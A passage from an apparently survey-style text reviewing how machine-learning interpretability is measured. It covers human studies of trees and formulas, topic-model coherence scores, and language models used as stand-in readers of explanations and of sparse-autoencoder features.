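Lage and colleagues recruited machine-learning graduate students and postdocs, seven for the census data and nine for a dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms. Each group answered eight questions about each of ten trees, and the procedure used earlier response times to choose each new tree. People got faster as the search went on. The search arrived at a tree with the shortest paths and fewest nodes on the mushroom data, and at one with the fewest features on the census data, although the procedure was not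 given any of these measures.

The evidence that people need different measures for different data is weak. Each dataset had only one search, with different people in each, and the groups were too small to show statistically significant differences. Some of the gain in speed could also have come from practice. The only check on this was one person who took the same quiz ten times and became about two seconds faster, which is a small gain compared with the differences between trees.

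At the end, the participants also used trees that were best by a size measure, and they were about as fast with these as with the trees from the search. The advantage of the search was that nobody had to know in advance which size measure to use.

Lage and colleagues hoped to recruit people through Amazon Mechanical Turk but gave up after a pilot. The 33 people who used a tree with medium path lengths averaged 31.6 seconds per question, and the 24 others who used a tree with long paths averaged 30.9. The medians were in the opposite order, at 26.9 seconds for the medium paths and 30.3 for the long ones. A whole search with groups of this size would have cost about $1,000 and still might not have shown a difference between the trees. The students and postdocs gave steadier results because the same people used every tree, so differences between fast and slow readers cancelled out. That design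 needs participants who will return for repeated quizzes, so it suits a hospital's own staff better than an online crowd.

### A formula learned from a survey

Lage and colleagues' procedure needs new people for each dataset. In *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020) tried to learn a measure once and reuse it. They used mathematical formulas as their models and generated 1,000 at random for an online survey. Each respondent answered eight multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence in each answer. Four questions tested simulation, for example by asking for a formula's approximate output for given inputs. The other four asked how a formula behaves as one variable changes, such as whether its value stays within bounds.

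The survey got 334 responses, or 2,672 answers, from the researchers' own institutions, Reddit and Twitter. Virgolin and colleagues described each formula by four counts and grouped the answers to formulas with the same counts. Each group's score was the share of correct answers multiplied by the average confidence, scaled to lie between zero and one. After they dropped groups with fewer than ten answers, 73 remained. They fitted a linear model to these and obtained, as a percentage,

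interpretability = 79.1 − 0.2*ℓ* − 0.5*n*ₒ − 3.4*n*ₙ − 4.5*n*꜀

Here *ℓ* is the size of the formula, counting variables, constants and operations. *n*ₒ is the number of operations, *n*ₙ is the number of operations other than basic arithmetic, such as sines and square roots, and *n*꜀ measures how deeply these non-arithmetic operations are nested directly inside each other.

The result differs sharply from a plain count of size. Adding another variable with a plus sign increases the size by two and the number of operations by one, which lowers the score by 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 points. Putting a sine directly inside an existing cosine adds less to the size, but it increases all four counts by one and lowers the score by 0.2 + 0.5 + 3.4 + 4.5 = 8.6 points.

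On held-out groups, the model explained a little over half of the variation in scores (*R*² = 0.545), with a mean error of 26%. That is a respectable fit for a model based on four counts and so little data. It is probably good enough to steer a search away from nested sines, but it is too rough to decide between two similar formulas.

Virgolin and colleagues then used the learned measure in an evolutionary algorithm that looks for formulas with good trade-offs between error and interpretability. The algorithm usually found longer formulas with fewer sines and logarithms than when it minimised formula size, and on most datasets the most accurate of these had lower errors on new data. They call the formulas "arguably more interpretable", but they didn't test them on people.

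The search also went beyond the survey by allowing exponentials and logarithms, which the survey didn't include, and formulas of up to 100 components, while the survey's formulas were at most four levels deep. The learned measure treats a logarithm exactly like a sine, but the survey can't show whether people do too.

### A measure for each user

A single measure also ignores differences between readers, which Páez considers essential. *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)* (Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues, 2021) therefore fits a separate measure to each user during the search. The user sees two formulas at a time and clicks on the more interpretable one. A small neural network is trained on the clicks to score formulas from six counts, and the search uses these scores. To reduce the number of clicks needed, the system prioritizes formulas whose scores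 are most uncertain. A run takes about ten minutes.

The 61 participants were engineering students in Italy and Sweden and did 49 runs on house prices and 45 on credit applications. To see how much the participants' measures differed, Virgolin and colleagues ranked about 9,000 formulas by each measure. They compared the rankings using a distance that is zero for identical orders and averages one for random orders. The average distance was about 0.13 between two participants, 0.20 between a participant and the 2020 formula, and 0.25 between a participant and plain size. A few pairs of participants disagreed much more.

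Most of these users could therefore have shared one measure, and it would have been better than size. But the agreement may be partly artificial, because every user's network first learned from the 2020 formula and the students had similar training. The variables also had only labels such as *x*₅ and *x*₁₂, so nobody could use knowledge of houses or credit. Doctors and patients reading formulas with named variables might differ much more.

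After each run, the students compared formulas produced with their own measure with equally accurate ones produced with the 2020 formula or size alone, without knowing which was which. For simple formulas, the choice of measure made no difference. For more complex ones, their own measure beat the 2020 formula by about 15% on house prices and 10% on credit. It beat size by 20% on house prices but lost to size by about 7% on credit, where the formulas were mostly simple sums. Virgolin and colleagues call the preference "only marginal".

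Unlike the survey, which recorded whether people answered correctly, the clicks record only which formula students preferred. The screen also showed each formula's size below it, which may have encouraged students to choose the smaller one.

### The matrix of tasks and methods

All these measures come from a single kind of task, and a measure that works for simulating a formula may not work for catching a doctor's mistakes. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a way to find out which measures suit which tasks, starting from an imagined matrix of real tasks and methods.

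Their idea was to factorise this matrix, as recommendation systems do with films and viewers. Each task *i* gets a short list of numbers *uᵢ*, and each method *j* gets a list *vⱼ* of the same length. A computer chooses them so that

performance(*i*, *j*) ≈ *uᵢ* · *vⱼ*

where the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If this works with short lists, a few hidden factors explain most of the results, and one can predict how a method will do on a task for which nobody has tested it. Doshi-Velez and Kim guess that the factors for tasks include how much time users have, how expert they are, and whether they need to understand one decision or the whole model. Preventing errors at a patient's bedside and moderating social media posts might turn out to be similar, since both involve quick decisions about single cases.

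Filling in the matrix would be expensive, so Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested shared collections of tasks, with experts who had agreed to do the testing. They also thought researchers could test guesses about the factors more cheaply on simplified tasks, but Buçinca and colleagues' later results are a reason for caution about that.

It isn't clear that anyone has built the matrix. Naik and Turán (2020) still described it as a proposed project in *Explanation from Specification*, and they took a different approach. They would ask the users of each application what kind of explanation they need, then design an algorithm to produce it. A chemist, for example, might want explanations in a language chemists already use to describe molecules. This avoids the work of building the matrix, but it relies on users knowing what will help them.

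Virgolin and colleagues presented their survey as a concrete version of Doshi-Velez and Kim's data-driven idea, though it covers only one class of model and no real application. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) looks for the properties of explanations that matter for a given task by first testing them on simulated users. These are machine-learning models with deliberate limits, such as rounding every number to one significant figure to imitate human memory. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) still calls the design of proxies an important open problem, because user studies are so expensive. It proposes measuring the time and memory a computer needs to run a model, which is another form of the operation count.

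### Topic models and a measure that stopped working

Researchers who validate a measure on people still need to know how long they can rely on it, and topic models are the best-documented case. A topic model sorts the words in a large collection of documents into topics, and users see each topic as a list of its most probable words. Social scientists and others use these lists to see what a collection is about, so a topic that nobody can understand is of little use to them.

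Researchers used to judge topic models by held-out likelihood, which measures how well a model predicts the words of new documents. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) checked this measure against people's responses. In its *word intrusion* test, people saw the five most probable words of a topic and one word from elsewhere, in random order, and had to find the intruder. Finding "apple" among "dog, cat, horse, pig, cow" is easy because the other words belong together. If the topic is incoherent, people can only guess. In a second test, people saw the start of a document with four topics and had to pick the topic that the model hadn't assigned to it. Doshi-Velez and Kim count such tests as a form of forward simulation.

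Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of model on articles from the *New York Times* and Wikipedia, with eight online workers answering each question. The correlated topic model usually had the best likelihood but did worst with people on both tests. Across all the models, higher likelihood tended to go with less success at finding the intruder. The field's standard measure was therefore misleading about whether people could make sense of the topics. Chang and colleagues suggested that someone might create "a computational proxy that simulates human judgments".

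Others soon did, with scores for *coherence*. The most popular, NPMI, measures how often two words *a* and *b* occur near each other, compared with what one would expect by chance:

NPMI(*a*, *b*) = log[ *P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) · *P*(*b*)) ] / −log *P*(*a*, *b*)

The probabilities come from counts in a reference collection, often in stretches of ten words. If each word occurs in 1% of the stretches and both occur together in 0.5%, the score is log 50 / log 200, or about 0.74. Two words score zero if they occur together only as often as chance predicts, and one if they never occur apart. A topic's score combines the scores of all the pairs among its top words. In 2014, Lau and colleagues found that such scores correlated positively with people's ratings and with their success at finding intruders. Doshi-Velez and Kim later asked for this kind of prior validation.

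Developers then stopped testing on people. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, examined 40 papers on newer topic models based on neural networks. All 40 claimed better coherence than earlier models, but none had systematically tested coherence on people. Nearly three-quarters didn't say which reference collection they had used, although the choice affects how well the coherence score matches human judgment.

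Hoyle and colleagues filled this gap by comparing automatic scores with human judgments of topics from one classical model and two neural ones. They trained the models on Wikipedia and *New York Times* articles, and had at least 15 people judge each topic. A neural model called D-VAE clearly had the highest NPMI scores, with the classical model second. People found intruders somewhat more often in D-VAE's topics but rated the classical model's topics higher, and both differences were small. The automatic scores correlated positively but modestly with human judgments, at no more than 0.48 for any version of the scores.

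They also estimated how often the scores would mislead someone choosing between models. To do this, they repeatedly drew two random sets of 50 topics and compared them. Depending on the version of the score and the test, between 19% and 48% of the differences that were significant by the automatic score didn't correspond to a real difference in human judgments.

One reason is that NPMI gives high scores to obscure topics, because rare technical words seldom occur apart. "Spore, basidia, spores, mycologist, hyphae" scores much higher than "station, line, bridge, railway, trains". People said they knew the words more than 90% of the time with the other two models, but only about 70% with D-VAE. Neural models may also have an unfair advantage, since many use word representations that are mathematically close to the statistics behind NPMI. Some neural models also had scores far above any in the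 2014 data, so nobody knew whether the correlation held in that range.

The original validation may also have been weaker than it looked. Hoyle and colleagues calculated that eight judges per topic, as used in both earlier studies, were too few to detect differences reliably. Human tests can also go wrong when people don't know the subject. Only 23% of people found the intruder in a topic that began "bedroom, room, bath, taxes", although readers of the *New York Times* property listings would recognise the topic. A mycologist might similarly recognise the topic on spores. When Hoyle and colleagues left out the answers of people who didn't know the words, D-VAE's results improved considerably, but NPMI still exaggerated the differences between models.

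These results are from 2021 and apply to the models of that time. They are still a warning for anyone who relies on path length, which may not match people's responses to trees with shape functions, just as NPMI did not match their responses to the neural models. A small forward simulation test comparing the new trees with ordinary ones of the same path length would show whether the measure still works.

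## Language models in place of human readers

Researchers could repeat tests like these for every new kind of model if they didn't need people to take them. Several groups have therefore tried replacing the human reader with a machine. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a system, such as a loan classifier, and generate explanations of some of its outputs.
2. Give the explanations to a second model, the *stand-in reader*, which has no access to the system itself.
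3. Have the stand-in predict the system's outputs for new inputs.
4. Compare its accuracy with its accuracy without explanations. The gain is the explanation's score.

When a language model replaces the human reader, its score looks like the result of forward simulation with people, but no person has read the explanation. The score is a proxy measure, like tree depth, and needs the same validation.

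### Agents trained for one task

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, trained a separate model, which they call an agent, for each kind of explanation. To test whether SHAP helps with predicting a classifier's output, they built a dataset in which each example contains a case, its SHAP scores and the classifier's output. The agent learned from some of the examples to predict the output from the case and its SHAP scores. They then rated SHAP by the agent's accuracy on new examples.

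Chen and colleagues compared agents with people on three tasks. The human results for forward simulation came from Hase and Bansal's experiment. In the counterfactual task, the reader had to say whether the output would rise if a certain feature increased. In the debugging task, the reader had to say whether someone had filled gaps in the training data with the average value. For each of these two tasks, they recruited 20 people per kind of explanation. The table shows the share of correct answers, with agent results taken from the agents that received the most data.

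| Task | Explanation | Agent | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forward simulation | LIME | 100% | 82% |
| | Anchor | 94% | 76% |
| | None | 89% | 71% |
| Counterfactual | LIME | 100% | 69% |
| | SHAP | 65% | 41% |
| | GAM (a separate curve for each feature) | 64% | 46% |
| | None | 60% | 49% |
| Debugging | SHAP | 100% | 67% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64% |
| | LIME | 76% | 48% |
| | None | 67% | 41% |

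When one explanation gave the agents a large advantage, it helped people too. Small differences among the agents' results didn't carry over to people. In the counterfactual task, agents did slightly better with SHAP than with no explanation, while people did slightly worse. Chen and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from such small differences and recommend agents only for choosing which explanations to test on people, a use their results support.

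The forward simulation results are less convincing than they look because the agent and the people did different tasks. The agent received an explanation of the case it had to predict, while Hase and Bansal withheld such explanations from their participants. LIME's weights nearly add up to the output, so the agent may have scored 100% by doing little more than adding them.

Tests on a trained agent also can't show whether deep trees are harder for people to understand. A tree contains everything needed to predict its own output, whatever its depth, so an agent able to follow trees would score 100% at depth four and at depth 40. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit when they set aside experiments like Lage and colleagues' work on rule sets. The rules in those experiments always determine the answer, and the open question is whether people can work it out.

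### A prompted language model

A language model can read an explanation without any special training. In *ALMANACS*, Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to predict how two much smaller language models would answer yes/no questions on topics such as moral dilemmas and hiring. They chose questions without a correct answer because otherwise an explanation could help GPT-4 predict a model's answers without revealing anything about that model. For example, an explanation that taught calculus would help GPT-4 predict how any model that was good at calculus would answer calculus questions.

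For each new question, GPT-4 saw ten similar questions with the small model's answers and explanations of them, but no explanation for the new question. It then estimated the probability that the small model would answer yes. The main measure of error was

*y* · log(*y* / *ŷ*) + (1 − *y*) · log((1 − *y*) / (1 − *ŷ*))

where *y* is the small model's actual probability of answering yes and *ŷ* is GPT-4's estimate. A perfect estimate gives zero. With natural logarithms, an estimate of 60% when the true figure is 80% gives about 0.09.

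Without explanations, GPT-4's average error was 0.10 for one small model and 0.08 for the other. With four kinds of explanation, including the small models' own step-by-step reasoning and lists of influential words, the averages were between 0.08 and 0.10, and none of the four reliably reduced the error.

GPT-4 could use a good explanation when Mills and colleagues tested it on an artificial model, a simple formula with five variables. Its error fell from 0.54 with no explanation to 0.30 with a rough description of which variables mattered, and to 0.16 with a list of the formula's weights and the scores that went into it.

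Mills and colleagues also paid ten labellers to spend 40 hours each making the same kind of predictions as GPT-4. Taking all the topics together, no explanation clearly helped the labellers either. This is encouraging but weak evidence that GPT-4 can stand in for people, because two insensitive tests could easily both show no effect. On the hiring questions, two kinds of explanation helped people but not GPT-4. GPT-4 was more accurate than the labellers on almost every topic, so it had less room to improve. Mills and colleagues infer that their benchmark is more likely to miss a useful explanation than to make a useless one look helpful.

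The opposite mistake, in which a language model follows an explanation that no person could, is the bigger danger for anyone comparing models by size. The explanation that helped GPT-4 most was a table of weights and scores, which Mills and colleagues didn't give to their labellers. The formula was a form of logistic regression, a kind of model that many of Slack and colleagues' participants couldn't work through. A language model might also follow a tree with 500 leaves that no doctor would finish reading. Mills and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, a copy of the network's weights would allow perfect prediction. They wanted a reader that could use only explanations legible to people, but their procedure doesn't guarantee one.

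### Comparisons on the same experiment

In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) ran Celar and Byrne's 2023 experiment on seven language models. An app gave verdicts on whether a person was over the alcohol limit for driving or whether an unfamiliar chemical was safe. It explained a verdict by stating either its cause or what would have changed it. Participants rated how helpful the explanations were, predicted the app's verdicts on new cases, and reported their confidence.

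The analysis produced nine statistical outcomes, such as whether one type of explanation was more helpful than the other. The two best language models, Qwen 2 72B and GPT-4o mini, reproduced six of them. Qwen matched people on every prediction outcome, but all seven models did worst on confidence.

The results also depended on decisions that a researcher has to make in advance. The smaller Llama 3 model agreed with people more than the larger one did, while the reverse was true for Qwen 2. Averaging several runs improved agreement in 11 of 14 comparisons. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues could identify the best set-up because they already had the human results. A researcher with a new explanation has no such results, so they can't know which set-up to trust. The original study may also have been in the language models' training data.

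*ConSim* (2025), which uses language models to read concept-based explanations, cites this work as evidence that conclusions drawn from simulated users "tend to correlate with human studies". One experiment with six matches out of nine is weak support for that, though *ConSim* also states that simulated users don't replace real ones.

A newer comparison, in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), was less favourable. It tested counterfactual simulation, in which a reader saw a language model's answer to a question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and predicted the model's answer to a variant, such as the same question about a sports car. Readers made each prediction first without the model's explanation of its first answer and then with it. The readers were 28 volunteers and two language models, one weaker and one stronger.

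Explanations raised the volunteers' accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, the weaker language model's by about 31 percentage points, and the stronger one's by about 15. The language models answered a wider set of questions, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a developer who relied on either model would have expected far more benefit than the volunteers got. Even the volunteers' gain could easily be chance. Hong and Roth collected 100 answers for each of seven kinds of variant, so two percentage points are about 14 extra correct answers out of 700. They nevertheless state in their abstract that explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy" for both people and language models.

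Some of the language models' gain may come from the scoring. On one kind of variant, the weaker model was right only 40.5% of the time without explanations, below the 50% expected from guessing. The models could apparently decline to guess, so the explanations may have raised their scores partly by getting them to answer more often. The questions also had factual answers, so an explanation could help by supplying facts, a problem that Mills and colleagues avoided.

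The volunteers' confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, far more than their accuracy justified. Some switched from a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to the model's next answer. A score based on a stand-in model's accuracy does not measure these effects on people.

The language model and the volunteers made the same prediction on about 60% of the questions that the volunteers answered, which is low for yes/no questions. Two readers who are each right 70% of the time and whose mistakes are unrelated would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the questions. So there is little sign that the language model and the people made the same mistakes.

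### Reading topics

Language models have done better at judging topics, where the coherence score NPMI had stopped matching people's judgments. In *ProxAnn*, Hoyle, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2025) designed a test that resembles how social scientists use topic models. A reader sees a topic's top 15 words and seven documents and writes a label for the category, then rates how well seven more documents fit the category and ranks them. A topic scores well if these judgments agree with the topic model's estimates of how strongly each document belongs to the topic.

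Hoyle and colleagues collected people's answers on 48 topics, half from Wikipedia articles and half from summaries of US bills, and gave the same tasks to six language models. To test whether a model could replace a person, they checked whose answers were closer to those of the remaining people. On the Wikipedia documents, the probability that GPT-4o mini did at least as well as a randomly chosen person was 0.56 for ratings and 0.68 for rankings. For the small model Llama 3.1 8B, the probabilities were only 0.22 and 0.36. Hoyle and colleagues call the best language models "statistically indistinguishable" from a human reader, which is slightly generous because their significance test gave the models a small allowance.

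They also tested whether the language models ranked the topics by quality in the same order as people did. In the table, 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Measure | Wikipedia, ratings | Bills, ratings | Wikipedia, rankings | Bills, rankings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NPMI | −0.15 | 0.01 | −0.18 | −0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.16 | −0.35 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
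| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| One person | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.18 |

The larger language models did about as well as one more person would have, and NPMI was useless. Each collection had only 24 topics, so the differences between the larger models mean little. The correlations are low for both people and models, so neither a single person nor a language model can reliably judge which topic is better.

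Hoyle and colleagues point out that their method replaces only one reader, whereas disagreement among several readers is a strong sign of a poor topic. The same would apply to a decision tree. If half of a hospital's doctors read a branch one way and half the other, the hospital needs to know, and a language model that imitates one typical doctor won't reveal the disagreement.

### Imitating people in general

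*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence that a language model can imitate people. The researchers further trained the language model Llama 3.1 70B on more than ten million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than specialised psychological models did in all but one of the experiments compared. It also predicted people's answers in a study of logical reasoning better than the original Llama did, although the training data contained no studies on that subject.

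Centaur also reproduced a human weakness. In one study, participants predicted the choices of either people or an artificial agent in economic games. Centaur correctly predicted people's choices 64% of the time but the agent's only 35%, and the human participants had shown the same pattern. This is relevant because a stand-in reader should fail where people fail, and forward simulation also requires predicting a machine. Still, these experiments cover subjects such as gambling, memory and learning, and success in them doesn't show that Centaur would read a decision tree as a person does.

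Centaur's predictions of response times would be especially valuable, because larger models slow readers down more reliably than they cause mistakes. Binz and colleagues accounted for 87% of the variation in response times using Centaur, compared with 75% using the original Llama and 77% using the psychological models. All three figures are high partly because the statistical method also counts variation explained by stable differences within the data, presumably including those between fast and slow people.

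Binz and colleagues derived response times from how uncertain Centaur's predictions were, because people tend to take longer when several responses are about equally likely. This method would probably fail for a deep tree, because someone who works through twelve questions takes a long time to reach a single certain answer.

### Features inside a language model

Researchers who study the internals of language models have the same difficulty with proxy measures. At each step, a model's activity is a long list of numbers that mean little individually. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that rewrites this list as a sum of a few *features* from a much larger collection. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something people recognise.

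*Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) gives the formulas for a common version, which in simplified form are

*z* = TopK(*W*₁(*x* − *b*)) and *x̂* = *W*₂*z* + *b*

where *x* is the original activity and *z* lists the strength of each feature. TopK keeps the *k* largest strengths and sets the others to zero. *W*₁, *W*₂ and *b* are learned numbers, and *x̂* is the reconstruction. Training minimises the reconstruction error, ‖*x* − *x̂*‖². The paper describes the purpose of this step as "to impose interpretability", although the formulas only limit how many features are active.

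The number of active features is a size measure, like the number of non-zero weights in a linear model. Researchers usually report it with the reconstruction error and the change in the language model's output when the reconstruction replaces the original activity. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) uses these measures but calls them insufficient. Like leaf counts, they don't measure what the features mean.

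Bills and colleagues (2023) had introduced an automatic score that does take meaning into account, originally for single neurons. One language model reads passages in which a neuron is active and writes a short description, such as "words about the weather". A language model then uses the description to predict how active the neuron will be on each word of other passages. The score is high if these predictions follow the neuron's real activity. This is forward simulation with a language model in place of the human reader, and its main advantage is scale. Bills and colleagues described every neuron in the language model GPT-2 XL, and Mills and colleagues cite this as a job too large for people to check.

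Later researchers found problems with both kinds of measure. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, evaluates a design called Matryoshka that arranges features in a hierarchy. Matryoshka reconstructed the activity slightly less well than other designs but was far better at keeping different concepts in separate features. Someone who chose an autoencoder by its reconstruction error could therefore reject the one most useful for telling concepts apart.

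A more basic problem with the automatic scores is that they fail to separate trained language models from networks with random weights, according to the title of *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), by Heap and colleagues. A random network has learned nothing, so its features can't reveal anything that training put there. One plausible reason it still scores well is that even a random network responds differently to different words. A feature that is active only on the word "Tuesday" is easy to describe and predict, whether or not the network uses it. A high score is therefore evidence that the description fits the feature, but not that the feature helps explain what the language model does.

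*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a way to check six of the tests in *SAEBench*. Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so the researchers use an artificial one built from about 16,000 known features. They train many autoencoders on it, measure how well each recovers the known features, and see whether the test scores agree with those measurements. They warn that progress in the field comes from small comparisons, so researchers who rely on an unreliable test can spend their effort on changes that only look like improvements. This kind of check is badly needed, but it concerns whether the features are correct. Even if a test passed, finding out whether anyone understands the features would still require testing people.

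### What a stand-in reader needs

A language model has to agree with people on the task for which it will replace them. The models that matched Celar and Byrne's participants on prediction did much worse on confidence, so agreement on one question doesn't guarantee agreement on another, even within one experiment. In another field, Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, compared GPT-4o with 30 people and found signs of bias and a lack of depth that kept it from simulating them accurately.

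Language models should also agree with people on the size of an effect. In *HumanStudy-Bench*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) rerun published experiments with simulated participants and measure separately whether the results match the originals in statistical significance and in effect size. In Hong and Roth's results, explanations appeared to help both people and language models, but a hospital would decide differently about a gain of two percentage points than about a gain of 15 or 31.

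A language model that stands in for human readers must have difficulty with the same things they do. To check this for decision trees, a researcher could start with trees that people have already used. If people are slower on long paths and make more mistakes with negated statements, the model's results should show some similar difficulty. If it scores nearly 100% on every tree, its scores can't help anyone choose between them. The researcher could handicap the model, for instance by limiting its memory, but would need data from people to know how strong the handicap should be.

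Each new language model needs to be checked against human readers. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes an earlier study in which different language models responded significantly differently to identical instructions. Only one of them reproduced the expected result that economists are less affected than laypeople by how a choice is worded. More capable models aren't necessarily better stand-ins for people. In 2023, GPT-4 could already predict other models better than people could, and Hong and Roth's stronger model gained only half as much from explanations as their weaker one. Most of the language models in these comparisons are now out of date, and their agreement with people is poor evidence about their successors.

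Stand-ins are already useful for ruling out explanations. If a well-trained agent can't predict a system any better with an explanation than without it, the explanation probably contains little that would help a person, unless people can combine it with knowledge the agent lacks. A researcher with ten candidate explanations could drop the worst seven this way and spend the participant budget on the other three.
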